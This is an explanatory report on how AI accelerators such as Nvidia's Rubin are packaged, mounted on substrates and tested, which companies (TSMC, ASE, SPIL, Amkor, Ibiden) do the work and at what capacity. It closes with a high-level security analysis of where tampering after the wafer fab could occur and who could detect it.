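# Chip packaging, substrates and final test as places to tamper with AI accelerators

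## How an AI accelerator is packaged and tested

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Data centres use thousands of them to train and run AI models. Manufacturing begins in a wafer fab, a factory that forms transistors and wiring on silicon discs called wafers. Each finished wafer holds dozens of copies of the processor, and a copy cut from the wafer is called a die. A bare die cannot do much because it has very little memory and its contacts are far too small for a circuit board. Packaging adds the memory, the power supply and the outside connections. Testing before, during and after packaging removes faulty parts.

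A foundry makes the processor, memory makers supply the memory, specialist board makers supply the substrate, and outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs) do much of the remaining work. This division of labour raises the question of whether someone could change a chip at a later step without the wafer fab ever seeing it. The answer depends on what each step adds to the chip and what it measures.

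Accelerators need elaborate packages mainly because lithography, the process that prints circuits with light, limits the size of a single die. A scanner exposes one field of the wafer at a time, and the largest field measures about 26 by 33 mm, according to Teradyne (2026), a maker of chip-testing machines. Engineers call that area one reticle, after the mask that holds the pattern. A designer who wants more circuitry than fits in one reticle has to join several dies in one package.

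According to Lockwood, Nvidia's Rubin GPU, a current example, contains two processor dies, each at the reticle limit, and 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes as stacks of memory dies. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the processor dies and joins them to the memory using its own method, chip on wafer on substrate (CoWoS). In the first half, chip on wafer (CoW), machines attach the processor dies and memory stacks to an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. In the second half, wafer on substrate (WoS), the interposer goes onto a substrate, a multilayer board that carries power and outside signals between the package and the circuit board.

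Nvidia does not publish its own production sequence, but TSMC and the test companies have described the usual steps for packages of this type.

| Step | Incoming parts and their supplier | Addition | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Processor wafer, from the foundry | None | Whether the circuits in each die work |
| Dicing | The same wafer | None | Edge damage; in newer flows, a second electrical test of each die |
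| Chip on wafer | Interposer wafer, from the foundry; HBM stacks, from a memory maker | Dies and memory on the interposer, with resin around them | Alignment and bump quality; in newer flows, an electrical test of the module |
| Wafer on substrate | Substrate, from a board maker | Solder joints between interposer and substrate | Alignment, warpage and joint quality |
| Lid | Metal lid or ring and heat-conducting film, from materials suppliers | A path for heat, and stiffness | Physical defects, by X-ray or ultrasound |
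| Burn-in | Finished package, from the assembler | None | Early failures under heat and electrical stress |
| Final test | Finished package | Settings in one-time-programmable fuses | Function, speed and power |
| System-level test | Package that has passed final test | None | Behaviour on a board with real software |

### Wafer test and dicing

Wafer test, or wafer sort, takes place before the wafer is cut. A prober presses fine contacts against the pads of a die, and automatic test equipment sends in signals and compares the results with the expected ones. According to *Test Flow for Advanced Packages* (2017) by Amkor, a large OSAT, the wafer still has its full thickness of about 800 µm at this point, and OSATs test for function rather than performance.

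Most of the test patterns are structural, and nobody runs an AI model at this stage. In scan testing, extra circuitry links the chip's storage elements into long chains so that the tester can load a known state, run the logic briefly and read out the result. Design software generates the patterns from models of common faults, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, or a signal that arrives too late. Vineet Pancholi of Amkor says in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations* that engineers typically apply these fault models at both wafer test and final test.

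A die that passes is called a known-good die, a term with a limited meaning. Teradyne's *System-Level Test in the AI Era* (2026) explains that such a die is structurally intact, has electrical values within their limits and functions correctly, all as judged against the intended design.

Manufacturers take so much care before assembly because one bad part can ruin a whole module, which *Burn-In at an Inflection Point* (Israni, 2026) values at $20,000 to $40,000 or more when finished. The paper uses illustrative yields of 80% for the processor chiplet and 95% for each memory stack. With one chiplet and eight untested stacks, every part would work in 0.8 × 0.95⁸, or about 53%, of packages. Israni also includes an optical component with a yield of 60%, which lowers the share to 32%.

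A saw then cuts the wafer into dies. Sawing can damage the edges of the dies, so some designers place small monitoring circuits there. A further electrical test of the separated dies is becoming more common. *Test Insertions and Test Challenges for AI-HPC in CoW[P]oS* (Hurtarte, 2025) shows it as a new step, done at several temperatures.

### High-bandwidth memory

The memory goes through its own production line before it reaches the packager. An HBM stack consists of dies of DRAM, the ordinary type of computer memory, on top of a base die that controls the flow of data in and out. Stacks have typically held up to 12 DRAM dies, and HBM4, the generation in Rubin, allows 16. The whole stack can be at most 775 µm tall, which is less than the thickness of one uncut wafer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test*.

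Two structures connect the layers, and both are also used elsewhere in the package. A through-silicon via (TSV) is a copper-filled hole running vertically through a piece of silicon. A microbump, a tiny copper pillar with a solder cap, joins a contact on one die to a contact on the next. In the newest memory stacks, the microbumps are only 20 to 30 µm apart.

HBM gets its speed from a wide interface. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes the HBM4 interface as 2,048 bits wide and compares Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, to a layout with two GPU dies and eight stacks. Eight HBM4 stacks would need more than 16,000 data connections to the processors, not counting power, ground and control. The wiring in an ordinary substrate is too coarse for that, which is why the interposer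 exists.

Memory makers test HBM at each stage of production. According to Hurtarte, they put the DRAM wafers through heat stress, hot and cold tests and repair, and run a logic test on the base-die wafer. After stacking, they apply more stress, check that the TSVs conduct, and test speed. Hurtarte also describes a newer test for stacks after cutting. The packager then receives a stack that the memory maker has declared good. Early testing makes sense because HBM can account for more than half the cost of the package.

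Memory makers now use a logic process for the HBM base die instead of a memory process. With custom HBM, the accelerator's designer can also put its own circuits into the base die, including the memory controller. Ahmad and colleagues report that Nvidia has announced custom HBM for Feynman, a future GPU.

### The interposer and the three forms of CoWoS

The oldest form, CoWoS-S, uses one large piece of silicon as the interposer. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* describes how a foundry makes it. The foundry starts with a blank wafer and makes the TSVs by etching deep, narrow holes partway through, lining them with an insulator and filling them with copper. It then covers the wafer with redistribution layers, which are flat layers of copper wiring separated by insulator. These layers carry signals sideways between dies, while the TSVs carry power and outside signals up and down. Finally, the foundry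 forms the pads and copper pillars that will connect to the dies.

Such an interposer holds wires and, in TSMC's version, capacitors that steady the supply voltage. It is called passive because it has no transistors. *Physical Security Roadmap for Heterogeneous Integration Technology* notes that active interposers, which contain transistors, also exist.

Silicon interposers are hard to enlarge. TSMC makes them bigger than one reticle by printing several fields side by side and stitching the wiring together at the borders. Hu, Liang and colleagues report in *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (TSMC, 2023) that stitching more than four masks slows production and makes errors at the boundaries hard to control. A larger piece of silicon is also more likely to contain a defect. TSMC's *CoWoS* page gives the limit for CoWoS-S as 3.3 reticles, or about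 2,700 mm².

CoWoS-R replaces the silicon interposer with one made of copper wiring in layers of polymer. The lines and the gaps between them can be as narrow as 2 µm. The polymer bends a little, which protects the solder joints below when the package heats up. TSMC has made CoWoS-R in volume since 2023.

CoWoS-L combines the two approaches. Small silicon bridges, which TSMC calls local silicon interconnects, carry the dense wiring between neighbouring dies, and a moulded resin interposer with coarser wiring holds the bridges in place. Each bridge is small, so a defect wastes little silicon, and TSMC can reuse the same bridge design in several products. Hu and colleagues built a test package with three processor dies, eight HBM stacks and more than ten bridges.

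Manufacture starts on a temporary carrier wafer, where TSMC forms copper posts that will carry power and signals vertically through the resin. Machines place the bridges between the posts. Resin fills the gaps, polishing flattens the surface, and a redistribution layer goes on top to connect the posts and bridges to the dies. The bridges are also known-good dies, because they have already passed their own tests.

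Bridges can also be active. *TSMC Packaging Technologies for Chiplets and 3D* (Yu, 2021) lists integrating active chips as an option for CoWoS-L, and Ahmad and colleagues considered TSMC ahead of Intel on active bridges.

Most of the largest accelerators now use CoWoS-L. *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？* (蘇, 2026), citing the research firm TrendForce, lists Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators and Meta's MTIA 400 as using it. Microsoft's Maia 200 uses CoWoS-S, which can hold two processor dies and eight memory stacks. *谁在抢CoWoS？*, from the financial news site 华尔街见闻, lists Nvidia's Vera CPU under CoWoS-R and its Quantum and Spectrum network switch chips under CoWoS-S. If Notebookcheck is right that Rubin's design covers about four reticles, against 3.3 for Blackwell, Rubin would not fit on TSMC's silicon interposer.

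Intel's EMIB, a competitor to CoWoS, uses silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of a full interposer. TrendForce expects Google to adopt a version of EMIB in 2027.

### Chip on wafer

For Rubin and other CoWoS-L products, the front of the interposer is complete before the expensive dies arrive. A placement machine sets the processor dies and memory stacks on the interposer wafer with their microbumps facing down, and an oven melts the solder. The microbumps are 30 to 60 µm apart, according to Hu and colleagues. Liquid resin then fills the gap under the dies and hardens, which protects the bumps from mechanical stress. A second resin encloses the sides of the dies.

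In CoWoS-S, the packager next turns the wafer over and grinds the silicon down to about 100 µm to expose the buried ends of the TSVs. Amkor notes that, for interposers in general, the vertical connections cannot be tested from end to end before this step. In CoWoS-L, TSMC adds another redistribution layer to the underside. In both forms, the packager then adds C4 bumps, the larger solder bumps that will join the module to the substrate, and saws the modules apart.

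Inspection at this stage is largely physical. Optical and X-ray machines measure dimensions, alignment and warpage, and check the state of the bumps and TSVs. Bumps that look good may still fail to conduct. Daniel Simoncelli of the test-equipment maker Advantest told Semiconductor Engineering that the links between processor and HBM are tested electrically once the processors are connected to the package.

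Teradyne wants to run that test earlier, on the module before it is attached to the substrate. This is difficult because a module may contain tens or hundreds of thousands of internal connections, but a tester can reach it only through the C4 bumps underneath. Under the IEEE 1838 standard, test circuits in the die that the tester can reach pass signals to the other dies and return the results. Testing the interposer alone is simpler. Hurtarte says that engineers can do it mainly by point-to-point continuity probing, which checks that each wire conducts from one end to the other.

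### The substrate

The substrate is in effect a small circuit board with very fine wiring. Early chip packages used ceramic, but it became too expensive as substrates grew. *Next Generation Advanced Substrate Technologies for Heterogeneous Integration*, a 2026 IEEE article, describes how manufacturers moved to cheaper organic resins and then to Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), which allowed finer lines with less signal loss.

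The substrate maker starts with the core, a stiff sheet of resin and woven glass cloth with copper wiring. Mechanical drills make the holes that connect its two faces. The maker then adds layers on both sides. For each layer, it presses a sheet of ABF onto the surface, cures it with heat, drills small holes with a laser, and cleans and roughens the film so that copper will stick. It then applies a very thin coat of copper and thickens it by electroplating, which forms the wires and fills or lines the holes.

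ABF contains no glass cloth, which makes laser drilling easier. According to the Polymer Innovation Blog, the film comes in thicknesses of 10 to 100 µm, and the many layers spread the connections from the chip's closely spaced bumps out to the much wider spacing of the solder balls below.

Engineers write a substrate's layer structure as three numbers. A "10-2-10" substrate has two layers in the core and ten on each side. *Glass Core Substrate Sector Research*, by aaig, reports that Intel showed a glass-core substrate with this structure, measuring 78 by 77 mm, in January 2026. Layer counts for Nvidia's products are harder to find. An anonymous industry presentation, *Advanced Packaging & Substrates*, gives 20 to 24 for Blackwell and 28 to 32 or more for Rubin, which are best read as estimates.

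The wiring becomes much coarser at each level from the silicon bridges out to the circuit board. Hu and colleagues report a line width of 0.8 µm for silicon bridges, and Yu gives 0.4 µm for bridges in InFO, a related family of TSMC packages. Cadence's *Why Ajinomoto Build-Up Film (ABF) Is Used in IC Packaging* puts the lower limit for lines on ABF at about 5 µm. The substrate maker AT&S gives 10 µm for chip substrates and 40 µm for dense circuit boards.

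| Level | Narrowest lines | Wiring layers | Spacing of the connections below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor die | Well below 0.1 µm | More than a dozen | 30–60 µm (microbumps) |
| Silicon interposer or bridge | 0.4–0.8 µm | About 4–8 | Roughly 100 µm (C4 bumps) |
| Polymer interposer | 2 µm | Up to about 9 | Roughly 100 µm (C4 bumps) |
| Substrate | 5–10 µm | About 20–30 in large AI packages | Much wider (solder balls) |
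| Dense circuit board | 40 µm | Varies | Connectors and cables |

A typical substrate line is wide enough to fit a dozen bridge wires side by side and is several hundred times as wide as a wire on the die.

### Lid, burn-in and the last tests

The assembler then solders the module to the substrate in a second soldering step, like the first but with the larger C4 bumps. Next, the assembler adds either a metal ring, which leaves the top of the dies open to a cooler, or a full lid with a heat-conducting film beneath it. Finished AI modules are now around 100 by 100 mm and will soon reach 150 by 150 mm, Jeorge Hurtarte of Teradyne told Semiconductor Engineering.

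Burn-in means running the chip under heat and electrical stress so that weak parts fail in the factory rather than in the data centre. Manufacturers would like to do this on the wafer, before they spend money on packaging, but the available power limits how much they can test at once. In Israni's example, a wafer with 80 dies drawing 350 W each needs 28 kW, but current equipment can supply only about 3.5 kW per wafer. The manufacturer can stress ten dies at a time or power only part of each die. Israni considers system-level burn-in or testing necessary for devices of 600 to 2,000 W, because the processor, memory and power supply heat one another in ways that single-die tests cannot reproduce.

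The order of the last steps varies, and Israni's list puts burn-in after the other two. At final test, the package sits in a socket, and automatic test equipment connects to it through its external contacts. The tester repeats many of the structural patterns from wafer test, now with the memory and the die-to-die links in place. It also measures speed and power so the manufacturer can sort the parts into grades. It may also trim circuits and write fuses, the one-time-programmable bits that hold a chip's settings and often its identity.

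System-level test comes closest to ordinary use. The package runs software on a board, which reveals faults that the earlier test patterns miss. JohnDavid Lancaster of IBM Research told Semiconductor Engineering that IBM runs AI workloads on the finished card while moving voltage and temperature away from their normal values, and checks that every bit of the result is correct. Parts that pass go to board and server makers, which test them again as part of a larger machine.

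## Which companies do the packaging and supply the substrates

TSMC makes the processor dies for most leading AI accelerators and also packages more of them than anyone else. It shares the packaging work with three OSATs: ASE of Taiwan, ASE's subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor of the United States. Other companies, most of them in Japan and Taiwan, make the substrates.

TSMC and Amkor publish addresses, spending plans and agreements, but very little about how many packages each plant makes or for which customers. That information comes mostly from equipment suppliers, investors and unnamed sources who talk to the press in Taiwan, South Korea and China. TrendForce's news service summarises many of these reports in English, so a figure cited to TrendForce often comes from a newspaper. Two articles that agree may also rely on the same source.

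### TSMC's plants in Taiwan

TSMC's address list includes six packaging plants, which the company calls "advanced backend fabs", all in western Taiwan. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times counts ten packaging facilities. The two counts may well be consistent, since one address can hold several buildings.

TSMC has described the role of only some of its plants. The fullest account of Chiayi is TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025), which relays information from supply-chain sources. The account covers three methods besides CoWoS. SoIC stacks dies directly on top of one another, WMCM joins several chips at wafer level, and CoPoS replaces the round interposer wafer with a rectangular panel.

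| Plant | Place | Role | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backend Fab 2 | Tainan | Packaging, no product named | TSMC |
| Backend Fab 3 | Longtan, Taoyuan | Packaging, no product named | TSMC |
| Backend Fab 5 | Taichung | Packaging, no product named | TSMC |
| Backend Fab 6 | Zhunan, Miaoli | SoIC, InFO, CoWoS and testing, with capacity that can move between them | TSMC |
| Backend Fab 7 (AP7) | Chiayi | SoIC, WMCM for Apple, and CoPoS from about the end of 2028 | TrendForce, from supply-chain sources |
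| Backend Fab 8 (AP8) | Tainan | Part of the current CoWoS expansion | Supply-chain reports |

TSMC is building a very large packaging site in Chiayi, but the reported plan for it does not include ordinary CoWoS. Counting TSMC's packaging plants therefore overstates how many handle today's accelerators. Some SoIC work does end up in accelerators, because AMD combines SoIC with CoWoS.

TSMC has also changed the plan. It delayed the first phase at Chiayi after archaeological remains were found there, and the second phase overtook the first. In January 2026, *TSMC reshapes advanced packaging expansion, shifting AP8, AP7, and US fab plans*, by Chen in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, reported further changes to the Chiayi, Tainan and American plans. By July, one Chiayi plant was in mass production and another was preparing to start, according to *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern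 Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026). The county government expects two more plants on the same 90-hectare site and expects the infrastructure to be complete by 2031.

### Arizona

TSMC makes advanced wafers in Arizona, but as of December 2025 it still had to ship them to Taiwan for assembly and testing, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times.

TSMC intends to change this. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, chairman C.C. Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total for wafer fabs and packaging plants there to $265 billion. He expected the new money to pay for at least four more factories, including some of each kind, but gave no schedule and said the timing would depend on the market. According to Roadshowing's summary of the October 2025 call, TSMC planned two packaging plants. Liberty Times' sources expected the first to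 be built on a plot TSMC had reserved for a wafer fab, with equipment arriving by the end of 2027.

Amkor is building its own packaging and test campus nearby, in Peoria. In October 2024 it signed a memorandum of understanding with TSMC, under which TSMC (2024) said it would buy complete packaging and test services there. On 16 June 2026 the companies announced a ten-year agreement, which Amkor (2026) describes as a framework for TSMC to buy advanced packaging and testing in Arizona. Amkor's chief executive describes a supply chain that runs from silicon to tested devices within the United States. The announcement does not specify products, volumes or an opening date, and Amkor warns investors that the campus may not be finished on time or as specified. According to press reports, production is expected in 2028.

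Until one of these plants opens, domestic wafer production does little to shorten the chain of custody after the fab. Chips will travel a shorter distance once Amkor's campus opens, but a second company will still handle them.

### How outsourcing grew

For years, TSMC used its own plants for most chip-on-wafer work, which places the dies and memory on the interposer. ASE, SPIL and Amkor did wafer-on-substrate work under technology licences from TSMC, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026), which summarises the South Korean newspaper ETNews. Under that arrangement, these companies receive a module with the dies already attached and set in resin.

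Demand for accelerators then exceeded the capacity of TSMC's plants. TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (2025), citing Commercial Times, reported that by December 2025 TSMC had begun to outsource selected products, mainly those with simpler redistribution layers. Large customers also wanted a second supply chain to avoid depending on one company, and OSATs had started to take on chip-on-wafer work. DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* reports that the Taiwanese foundry UMC is also expanding in this field.

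In August 2026 ETNews reported that TSMC had decided to widen chip-on-wafer outsourcing to ASE and other OSATs. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Outsourcing, Boosting Orders for Korean Post-Processing Equipment Makers* said the handover had begun at the start of that month. Asia Business Daily says TSMC had previously outsourced only the substrate step, while ETNews says TSMC had already outsourced limited volumes of chip-on-wafer work. ETNews's account fits the December reports better. Both newspapers rely on unnamed industry sources.

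ETNews also reported that the OSATs' new equipment orders would be mainly for machines to cut wafers and interposers and to bond chips. If so, the OSATs will handle bare processor dies, which they do not do when TSMC sends them moulded modules.

Under a separate proposal, TSMC would do none of the packaging for some chips. In June 2026 the Taiwanese outlet Mirror Daily reported that ASE and SPIL were building their own chip-on-wafer lines with backing from customers such as AMD. The chip designer would have TSMC make the wafers and ship them straight to ASE or SPIL, which would carry out the whole CoWoS process. Mirror Daily's sources said that the large chip designers proposed this and that TSMC is not leading it.

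| Arrangement | Chip on wafer | Wafer on substrate | What leaves TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC does both halves | TSMC | TSMC | An assembled package |
| Long-standing outsourcing | TSMC | OSAT | A moulded module on its interposer |
| Wider outsourcing, reported August 2026 | OSAT, working for TSMC | OSAT | Processor dies, still on the wafer |
| Direct shipment, reported June 2026 | OSAT, working for the chip designer | OSAT | Processor dies, still on the wafer |

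The last two arrangements look alike on the factory floor but differ in who is responsible. When TSMC subcontracts, it still answers to the chip designer for the finished work, so it has a commercial reason to audit the OSAT. With direct shipment, auditing the OSAT falls to the chip designer.

The OSATs seem to expect the work to last, judging by their spending. ASE has set its 2026 capital budget at $10.5 billion, up 98% from the previous year, according to Asia Business Daily. SPIL broke ground in August on a plant in Douliu that will cost nearly NT$100 billion and begin CoWoS work in 2028, according to TrendForce's *ASE’s SPIL Breaks Ground on Nearly TWD 100B Plant in Douliu* (2026). SPIL already operates in Huwei, Taichung, Changhua, Hsinchu and Tainan. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang attended the opening of SPIL's Tanzi facility in January 2025. AMD announced in May 2026 that it was developing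 a bridge-based packaging method with ASE and SPIL.

### Capacity, and the OSATs' share of it

The industry measures CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers per month. TSMC does not disclose its figure, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. On the July 2026 call, Wei said only that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Investors quoted by Economic Daily News in June estimated that TSMC would reach about 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, as reported in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). In March, the research firm IDC's *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026) gave TSMC's target as 125,000. The 2027 forecast in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) comes from what DIGITIMES itself calls market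 chatter.

| Period | TSMC's CoWoS wafers per month | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI, from industry estimates |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI, from industry estimates |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–80,000 | Epoch AI; TrendForce, December 2025 |
| August 2026 | 90,000–120,000 | Asia Business Daily |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce, June 2026 |
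| 2027 (forecast) | 200,000 or more | Chen, July 2026 |
| End of 2027 (forecast) | 220,000 | TrendForce, August 2026 |

The June report also forecasts that OSATs will provide 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. By these estimates, OSATs would hold between a quarter and a third of the industry's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026. Their share would be 26% if they reach 50,000 and TSMC reaches 140,000 (50 ÷ 190), and 33% if they reach 60,000 and TSMC reaches 120,000 (60 ÷ 180). The range is rough because the report describes the OSAT wafers as new capacity, which may leave out older lines, and does not specify whether each line can do both halves of the process.

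The OSATs' share of the substrate step could be much higher than their share of capacity, because a module that TSMC assembles on its own interposer counts towards TSMC's capacity even if Amkor or SPIL later solders it to the substrate. For example, if TSMC runs 130,000 wafers a month and sends half of them out for that step, and OSATs run another 55,000 from start to finish, then OSATs have 30% of the capacity but attach substrates to 65% of the modules (120,000 of 185,000 wafers' worth). The half is an assumption, since nobody has published the real proportion.

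Year-end capacity also overstates a year's output when capacity is growing fast, because most of the year's chips are made on fewer machines than are installed by December. Epoch AI estimates that 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers were available for accelerators shipped in 2025. Twelve months at the year-end rate of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month would have given 780,000 to 900,000. Comparing the midpoints of these ranges, the estimated supply was about 28% lower.

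The same correction applies to Nvidia's share. The Chinese technology site Mydrivers reported that Nvidia had reserved 800,000 to 850,000 of TSMC's CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of the year's total. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to between 130,000 and 140,000, the total for the year is about 1.2 to 1.26 million, and Nvidia's share is between 63% and 71%.

Larger packages reduce output further. By area alone, a 300 mm wafer has room for about 25 interposers of 3.3 reticles, the limit for CoWoS-S. It has room for about 15 of 5.5 reticles, a size TSMC now makes in volume, and fewer than six of 14 reticles, which TSMC plans for 2029. The true numbers are lower because rectangles waste space at the edge of a round wafer. Defects currently reduce output only slightly. TSMC's vice president for packaging, Jun He, put yields above 98% for several AI products at 5.5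 reticles.

### Who tests the chips

Testing is the step with the least public information. No chip designer publishes a list of which company tests which accelerator, and the available evidence is about companies rather than products.

TSMC does some testing itself, including advanced testing at its Zhunan plant. Wei told analysts in July that some customers' products now need many more testing machines, which has caused a shortage and forced TSMC to spend more on them. He did not distinguish wafer test from final test.

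ASE has a growing role in wafer test, also called chip probing. Zeng attributes ASE's recent growth to wafer test and to attaching modules to substrates, work it took on as TSMC ran short of capacity. He expects final test, system-level test and complete packaging to drive the next phase of growth, as AI processors and custom AI chips enter ASE's pipeline. His forecast, from March 2026, implies that ASE's role in final test for accelerators was still modest then.

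Amkor offers both packaging and testing. Reiser (2026) reports in *Amkor Stock Rises on Taiwan Semiconductor Partnership* that Amkor tests and packages chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia, AMD and Apple. This doesn't establish that Amkor tests their largest AI accelerators, since all three companies sell many other chips.

King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese company that specialises in testing, has long worked for Nvidia, and the trade press often names it as a final-test supplier for Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia does not publish King Yuan's share of the work. How testing is divided among suppliers is even less clear for custom chips, such as those Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

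An outsider can say with some confidence that TSMC or an OSAT assembled a given accelerator, but usually cannot say which company wrote its fuses. This gap matters because a chip may receive its settings and keys at final test.

### Who makes the substrates

The Japanese company Ibiden has dominated the supply of substrates for AI servers. *AI Server Build-up Substrate Industry Market Share and Trend* (SEMIVISION, 2024) puts its share of this segment in 2023 at 85%, with Taiwan's Unimicron at 10% and all other suppliers at 5%. SEMIVISION cites company data and the industry body TPCA as its sources. In September 2024, it forecast that Ibiden's share would fall to 55% in 2026 and Unimicron's would rise. That forecast predates much of the recent growth in demand, so it is weak evidence for the position today.

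The other makers of high-end substrates include Shinko Electric in Japan, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus in Taiwan, AT&S in Austria and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea. They sell to makers of many kinds of processors, so a company's share of all substrates may be very different from its share of substrates for AI accelerators.

Most of these companies buy the insulating film, ABF, from Ajinomoto, the Japanese food and chemicals company that developed it. Trade articles commonly put Ajinomoto's market share above 95%, but they give no date or method for the figure, which covers film for computers of all kinds. It is safest to call Ajinomoto the dominant supplier without giving an exact percentage.

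Substrates are scarce too. Counterpoint Research estimated that an advanced AI chip uses about ten times as much ABF as a traditional PC chip, and expected a 20% supply gap until new factories open in 2027. Substrates are scarce partly because there is a shortage of T-glass, the high-strength glass fibre that stiffens the core. Large substrates are also hard to make, and many fail inspection. Counterpoint advised AI companies to secure capacity for several years ahead, which would tie them more closely to their current suppliers.

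New designs could change who does this work. In June 2026 DIGITIMES reported that TSMC had teamed up with Ibiden and the display maker Innolux on CoPoS and glass substrates (Chen, 2026, *TSMC reportedly teams with Ibiden, Innolux to push CoPoS, glass substrates*). Wei confirmed in July that TSMC was working with a substrate vendor, without naming it, and said TSMC's pilot line needed about another year to mature. TrendForce expects Nvidia's Feynman to be the first product to use CoPoS, with full production in 2028 or 2029. Nvidia is also developing a method called CoWoP, according to Economic Daily News. It would place the interposer directly on the circuit board, removing the substrate and passing its job to the board makers. SPIL reportedly leads that project with several board makers.

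### What concentration means for tampering

CoWoS lines make almost nothing but AI hardware, while wafer fabs also make chips for phones, laptops, cars and much else. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of the output of advanced logic dies. These estimates are based on revenue and assumed chip specifications, but modest errors would not close the gap. Someone who wanted to target AI accelerators would therefore find that they make up a much larger share of the work on a packaging line than in a fab.

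A line that processes 10,000 wafers a month, with up to 15 interposers on each, could produce nearly 150,000 packages a month.

One tamperer could reach less of the market than a company's share suggests. Each accelerator model has its own interposer and substrate, made from its own design files. Altering a substrate pattern at Ibiden would therefore affect only one product, and the tamperer would have to repeat the work for the next. A change to shared equipment, materials or test software could affect several products, but it would be harder to make useful because it would have to suit all of them. A company may also make different customers' products in separate buildings with separate staff.

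Spreading the work over more sites does not by itself lower the average risk. Suppose every site has a 1% chance of being compromised and all sites are the same size. With one site, there is a 1% chance that every chip is affected. With ten independent sites, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, but each compromise affects only a tenth of the chips. On average, 1% of chips are affected in both cases. Ten sites are better for a buyer who fears losing a whole fleet at once, but one site is better if even a single bad chip would be intolerable.

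The case for fewer sites is that the 1% need not stay fixed. Inspectors, cameras and background checks cost money at every site, so the same budget pays for more of them per site when it covers ten sites instead of forty. TSMC also has a lot to lose from tampering. Wei named customer trust as one of the three foundations of its business, and a proven case would damage that trust with every large customer at once.

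A dominant supplier is also hard to inspect without its consent. Chip designers who cannot get enough packages have little power to demand access, and they cannot quickly move elsewhere. Equipment for new CoWoS lines took at least seven to nine months to arrive in mid-2026, according to Chen's July report. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* still gave lead times of up to eight months and described a possible price rise that TSMC had not confirmed. A buyer with two packagers has some leverage and can compare their work, because the same die packaged in two places should have the same wiring and behaviour.

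For now, the number of sites is growing quickly. TSMC is building 25 wafer fabs and packaging plants in 2026, compared with five or six in a normal year, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). ASE, SPIL and Amkor are also adding plants. Each new plant needs new staff, machines and transport routes, and the people responsible for security have to vet all of them while customers press for more chips.

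## What tampering after the wafer fab would mean, and what has happened so far

The usual worry about packaging plants is that someone could alter a chip there and "the fab would never see" the change. That sentence combines four claims:

1. Companies add parts and data to the chip after the die leaves the fab.
2. Some of those parts or data could carry a malicious change.
3. The change could reach something valuable, such as an AI model, a secret key or the chip's ability to keep working.
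4. Later checks would miss it.

All four conditions have to hold for the same part. A lid, for example, is added late but carries no signals. A packager cannot redesign the circuits of the processor die, even though that die handles every secret in the package. Concern is most reasonable about the few parts that are added late and also handle data, power or keys.

### Additions after the fab

The first claim is true. The processor dies are joined to the memory, interposer and substrate after leaving the wafer plant. Final test can then change the dies themselves by writing fuse settings, sometimes with an identity and keys.

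Tampering "after the fab" happens later, but not always in a different kind of factory. According to *Physical Security Roadmap for Heterogeneous Integration Technology*, silicon interposers need photolithography, etching and polishing, just as processor wafers do. Someone tampering with one might therefore be working inside a wafer fab, quite possibly one of TSMC's. The same is true of the silicon bridges in CoWoS-L.

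According to the article, interposers usually need neither the high-end equipment nor the skills that transistors require, and this is one of the main reasons for their security problems. More factories could make a rogue interposer than a rogue processor. But the tamperer would still have to get it onto a production line in place of the real one, at a size and yield that few companies can match.

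### Who can see what

Whether "the fab" would see a change depends on whether the term means the building where wafers are made or the company that runs it. The phrase also leaves out the chip's designer, which can observe different things from either.

| Party | Sees for itself | Learns from others, if at all |
|---|---|---|
| Plant that made the processor wafer | The dies and their wafer-level measurements | Everything about the package |
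| TSMC as a company | Also the interposer and assembly, when its own plants do that work | How the substrate was made; steps at an OSAT |
| OSAT | Incoming parts and its own assembly or test steps | The circuits inside the dies |
| Substrate maker | Its own boards | Everything else in the package |
| Chip designer | The designs it commissioned, and finished packages | What happened to each unit on each line |

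Staff at the wafer plant have no routine reason to look at finished packages, except failed ones returned for analysis. The phrase is correct in that narrow sense, but TSMC as a company sees much more, until an OSAT takes over.

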